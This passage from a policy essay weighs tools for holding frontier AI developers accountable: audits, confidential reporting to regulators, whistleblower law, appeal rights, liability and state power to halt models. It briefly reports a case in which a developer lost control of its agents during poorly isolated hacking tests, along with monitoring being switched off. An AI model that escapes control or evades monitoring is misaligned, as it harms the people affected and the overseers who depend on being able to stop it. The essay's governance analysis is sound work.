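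Access required by law has its own problems. Few people can evaluate frontier models, and many of them have worked for the developers, hope to, or have friends there. Policy experts move to the developers too. Two contributors to the report by Ziosi and colleagues have since joined Anthropic and OpenAI. Confidentiality rules can also stop auditors from passing on what they find. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis of a 2025 version of AB 1405, a bill to regulate AI auditors, listed when an auditor could disclose a client's information, including in response to a subpoena or a regulator's official inquiry. Under a rule like that, an auditor could answer a regulator who already knew what to ask, but might not be free to report a problem without being asked.

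The journalist Khari Johnson (2026) reports in *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* that dozens of countries want compulsory AI audits and that lawmakers are still learning about the pitfalls. Gujarat's experience suggests that paying auditors from a common fund to which all developers contribute would avoid at least one of these pitfalls.

### Telling a regulator instead of the public

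A regulator could receive the evidence that Anthropic redacted. It would not use the evidence to build a rival model, and with proper security it would not expose weaknesses to hackers. People may also be more candid when what they write will not be made public. For example, American pilots can report their own mistakes to NASA, which removes identifying details before sharing the lessons, and the aviation regulator generally does not penalise an honest mistake that a pilot reports promptly.

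The drawback is that the public then has to trust the regulator. Anthropic cites bank examiners as a model, but the failure of Silicon Valley Bank in March 2023 shows the risk. Supervisors had 31 unresolved findings against the bank when it failed, about three times as many as at similar banks, according to the Federal Reserve's own review that year. They had seen many of the problems and had legal authority over the bank, but did not make it fix them quickly enough. Because their findings were confidential, outsiders could not question the delay.

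Publishing a bad finding about a bank can start a bank run that destroys the bank, but this reason for secrecy mostly doesn't apply to AI. An AI regulator could safely publish how many serious findings each developer has left unresolved, and for how long, without describing any of them. It could also release the evidence after a delay, as the Federal Reserve does with its meeting transcripts. Details that would help a competitor today would probably be of little use to it in three years, and people would know they could eventually judge the regulator's actions.

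### Protecting employees who speak up

An employee can reveal what the company kept even from its auditors. This repairs the disclosure link and raises q, the chance in the deterrence condition that a breach comes to light. Outsiders may have no other way to learn that a manager ignored a warning that nobody wrote down.

Companies can quite easily discourage staff from speaking out. In May 2024 Vox revealed that OpenAI had asked departing staff to sign agreements never to criticise the company, and that those who refused risked losing equity they had already earned. OpenAI dropped the practice after the publicity. A company can also restrict sensitive information to so few people that it would know at once who had disclosed it.

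SB 53 forbids frontier developers from retaliating against certain employees who report dangers. Winshell (2025) reports in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that late amendments narrowed who qualifies and weakened safeguards that critics had wanted. The final law covers employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. It leaves out a contractor who tests models, and an engineer on another team who notices that someone has turned off the monitoring.

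The employee must also reasonably believe that the company is violating SB 53 or is creating a specific and substantial danger through a catastrophic risk, which under that law involves mass casualties or enormous damage. Suppose an OpenAI employee had warned the Attorney General in June 2026 that the company's hacking tests were not properly isolated. She would have been right, but the attack the next month injured nobody, so the company's lawyers could have argued that her warning did not meet the standard.

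An older California law would have given her some protection, because it covers any employee who reports a suspected violation of the law to the government. The remaining gap is for employees who report dangers that break no law, and such dangers are common in a field with so few rules. SB 53 also does not protect employees who go to journalists. It does not list outside evaluators among the people employees can safely report to, so someone at Anthropic who tells METR something damaging depends largely on the company's assurance that it wants its staff to talk.

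AB 1 would strengthen whistleblower protections. It would also lower the threshold for catastrophic risk from 50 deaths or serious injuries to one, according to Lost Coast Outpost's *What Counts as Catastrophic Risk?* (2026). The lower threshold would probably widen the range of warnings that the law protects. Even so, whistleblowers are an unreliable source of information. They decide when to speak, may misunderstand what they have seen, and usually lose their careers in the industry despite legal protection. They are most useful for telling an auditor or a prosecutor where to look.

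### A right to contest decisions

Auditors and employees bring information to a forum, but the person a decision affects may have no way to use it. A right to contest the decision repairs the questioning link, and also the judgement link if someone independent must reconsider the decision. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* argues that anyone wrongly refused a loan or a job by an algorithm should be able to file a complaint, have the mistake corrected and, if necessary, receive compensation. It describes a hiring system that recommends equal proportions of each group but gives applicants no way to correct its results. This system might pass a statistical audit even though an applicant could do nothing about a wrong entry on her record.

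The usual way to weaken the right to appeal is to make appealing exhausting. Suppose a bank's model wrongly refuses 1,000 people. If one in twenty appeals and 60 per cent of those win, the bank corrects 30 mistakes and leaves the other 970 in place. The bank might even advertise its appeals process as proof of fairness. Cheaper appeals and free advice would help, but a better rule would require the bank to recheck every similar case whenever an appeal reveals a fault in the model, so that one person's appeal could help all 1,000.

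The body that hears the appeal also needs authority. Under the EU's Digital Services Act, if a platform removes a user's post, the user can complain to the platform and then go to a certified outside body. But the outside body's decision does not bind the platform, so this is what Fox calls soft accountability.

It is harder to say who should be able to contest the decision to train or release a frontier model. Under Pamuk's proposal, officials would have to justify a whole system in public. Citizens could dispute that justification, but they would still need a body to hear their objections. California's environmental law shows one way to provide this. Before a public agency approves a large project, it must publish a report on the likely effects and answer the public's comments, and opponents can sue if the report or the answers are inadequate.

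People can use a right to contest for their own ends. Neighbours used the same law for years to delay housing they did not want, until the state exempted much new urban housing in 2025. An AI developer could just as easily challenge a competitor's model for commercial reasons. This is a reason to limit who can bring a challenge and how long it can take, rather than to ban challenges altogether.

### Making companies pay for harm

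Liability adds the last link in the chain, consequences, by letting victims sue without waiting for a regulator to act. In a lawsuit, a court can also order the company to hand over documents that no disclosure law covers.

Victims who sue for negligence have to prove that the company was careless and that its carelessness caused the harm, which is hard because the company holds all the relevant records. A European Union directive adopted in 2024 addresses this problem. It treats software, including AI, as a product, and applies to products put on the market after 9 December 2026. If a company refuses to disclose evidence that a court has ordered it to produce, the court presumes that the product was defective. Most disclosure laws, by contrast, impose little penalty for secrecy.

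The directive covers death, injury, damaged property and lost data, but only for individuals. Hugging Face could not have used it against OpenAI, and neither could someone who suffered discrimination without any of these losses.

Companies can block liability less visibly, for example through contracts that send disputes to private arbitration or settlements that require victims to keep quiet. They can also lobby against it. Winshell reports that California's legislators gave up liability provisions to get SB 53 passed. And some victims do not want to sue. Hugging Face had commercial reasons to stay on good terms with the industry, since it worked with OpenAI after the attack and Anthropic named it in October as a possible evaluator of Anthropic's models.

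Liability is a limited deterrent to the worst accidents because a company cannot pay more than it has, and better laws cannot entirely remove that limit. Suppose a company worth $50 billion runs a 1 per cent risk of causing $1 trillion of damage. The expected damage is $10 billion, but the company's expected loss is only 1 per cent of $50 billion, or $500 million. It has no financial reason to spend more than that on prevention, even though prevention could be worth up to $10 billion to society. Economists call this the judgment-proof problem. Compulsory insurance normally helps, since insurers inspect what they cover, but Anthropic has warned its investors that a catastrophe could exceed what the whole insurance industry can pay.

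### Who can stop a system?

A power to delay or stop a system can prevent harm that no company could pay for afterwards. None of the embedded evaluators has this power by the standard in *Who Can Say No?*, because under the published terms they can report but cannot halt a training run.

Such an order would also be a far heavier penalty than the fines in most disclosure laws. If a company had $20 billion in annual revenue, all of it dependent on one model, a week's suspension would cost it about $384 million. The maximum fine under SB 53 is $1 million per violation. With the starting probabilities in the earlier deterrence example, replacing the fine with a week's suspension would raise the expected penalty from $45,000 to about $17 million.

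Newsom vetoed a bill with a "kill switch" in 2024 and still calls that "the right decision at the time", but in November 2026 his administration recommended letting state officials order an immediate shutdown of dangerous systems, according to Lost Coast Outpost's *Newsom Touts an AI Kill Switch to Halt Dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic Releases* (2026). AB 1 would give this power to the Office of Emergency Services, which could suspend a model's training, use or release, as Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026) explains.

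State Senator Josh Becker's SB 27, introduced the same day, goes further. Developers would publish monthly reports on how they divide their computing among research, customers and reducing risk, and an independent party would verify the figures. Most disclosure laws only require reports, but this bill would also let the state limit the computing used for frontier research, or delay the use of a new model to automate that research. Computing is also easier to measure than danger, though a developer might relabel ordinary research as safety work, which would be hard to disprove because the two overlap.

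Other bills go further still. KTVU's *California senators introduce 'landmark' AI bills* (2026) describes a package that includes a temporary moratorium on self-improving AI.

The power to stop a system depends on the weaker additions, because officials cannot stop what they do not know about. AB 1 would require developers to report losses of control within 24 hours, or within one hour if lives were at imminent risk. But California says OpenAI claims it learned that it had lost control of its agents only when Hugging Face told it. If so, even a one-hour deadline would have made no difference. An evaluator inside the company might have noticed earlier. The power also fails once a model's weights are on thousands of computers, because nobody can recall them.

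Congress may remove the state's power before anyone uses it. Newsweek reports that a bipartisan draft of the Great American AI Act would override state laws on AI model development for three years. Its sponsors have not formally introduced the bill.

### Who checks the state?

An official who can shut down an AI company's main product can use that power to demand other things from the company. In *National Rifle Association v. Vullo* (2024), the US Supreme Court considered a claim that New York's financial regulator had pressed insurers and banks to cut ties with the NRA because she disliked its politics. The Court held unanimously that, if the allegations were true, she had violated the right to free speech. She allegedly targeted the NRA by pressing firms that had good reason to keep her happy. Millions of people ask chatbots about politics, so a governor whose officials can suspend a model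 would have similar power to influence what it tells them.

Honest officials can do damage too, by stopping a harmless model or by setting a limit that soon makes no sense. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz supports both California bills, but he writes in *RTFB* (2026) that a year earlier he would not have endorsed a bill like SB 27, for fear that the state would implement it badly or too aggressively. He now thinks the danger from AI is urgent enough to take that risk. Someone who expects slower progress could accept all his facts and still reject the bill.

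He is less worried that the large developers will capture the new rules, because the main restrictions would apply only to frontier developers. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google would therefore be at a disadvantage to everyone else, which answers the charge that the bills protect them from small competitors. Capture could still happen more slowly, if the state relies on the developers for its expertise and gradually comes to see risks as they do.

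These objections are stronger against some powers than others. An order that stops one model for a few days, for written reasons that a judge can review immediately, is fairly hard to abuse. An open-ended power to decide how fast a whole industry may advance is much easier to abuse, and courts are poorly equipped to review it because they would have to judge the technical forecasts behind it. The legislature could make such limits expire unless it renewed them, and could apply the same audits to AI systems the state uses.

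Secrecy would undermine most of these protections. If the state could issue an emergency order in secret and forbid the company to disclose it, outsiders couldn't tell whether officials had stopped a dangerous model or punished a company whose chatbot had embarrassed the governor.
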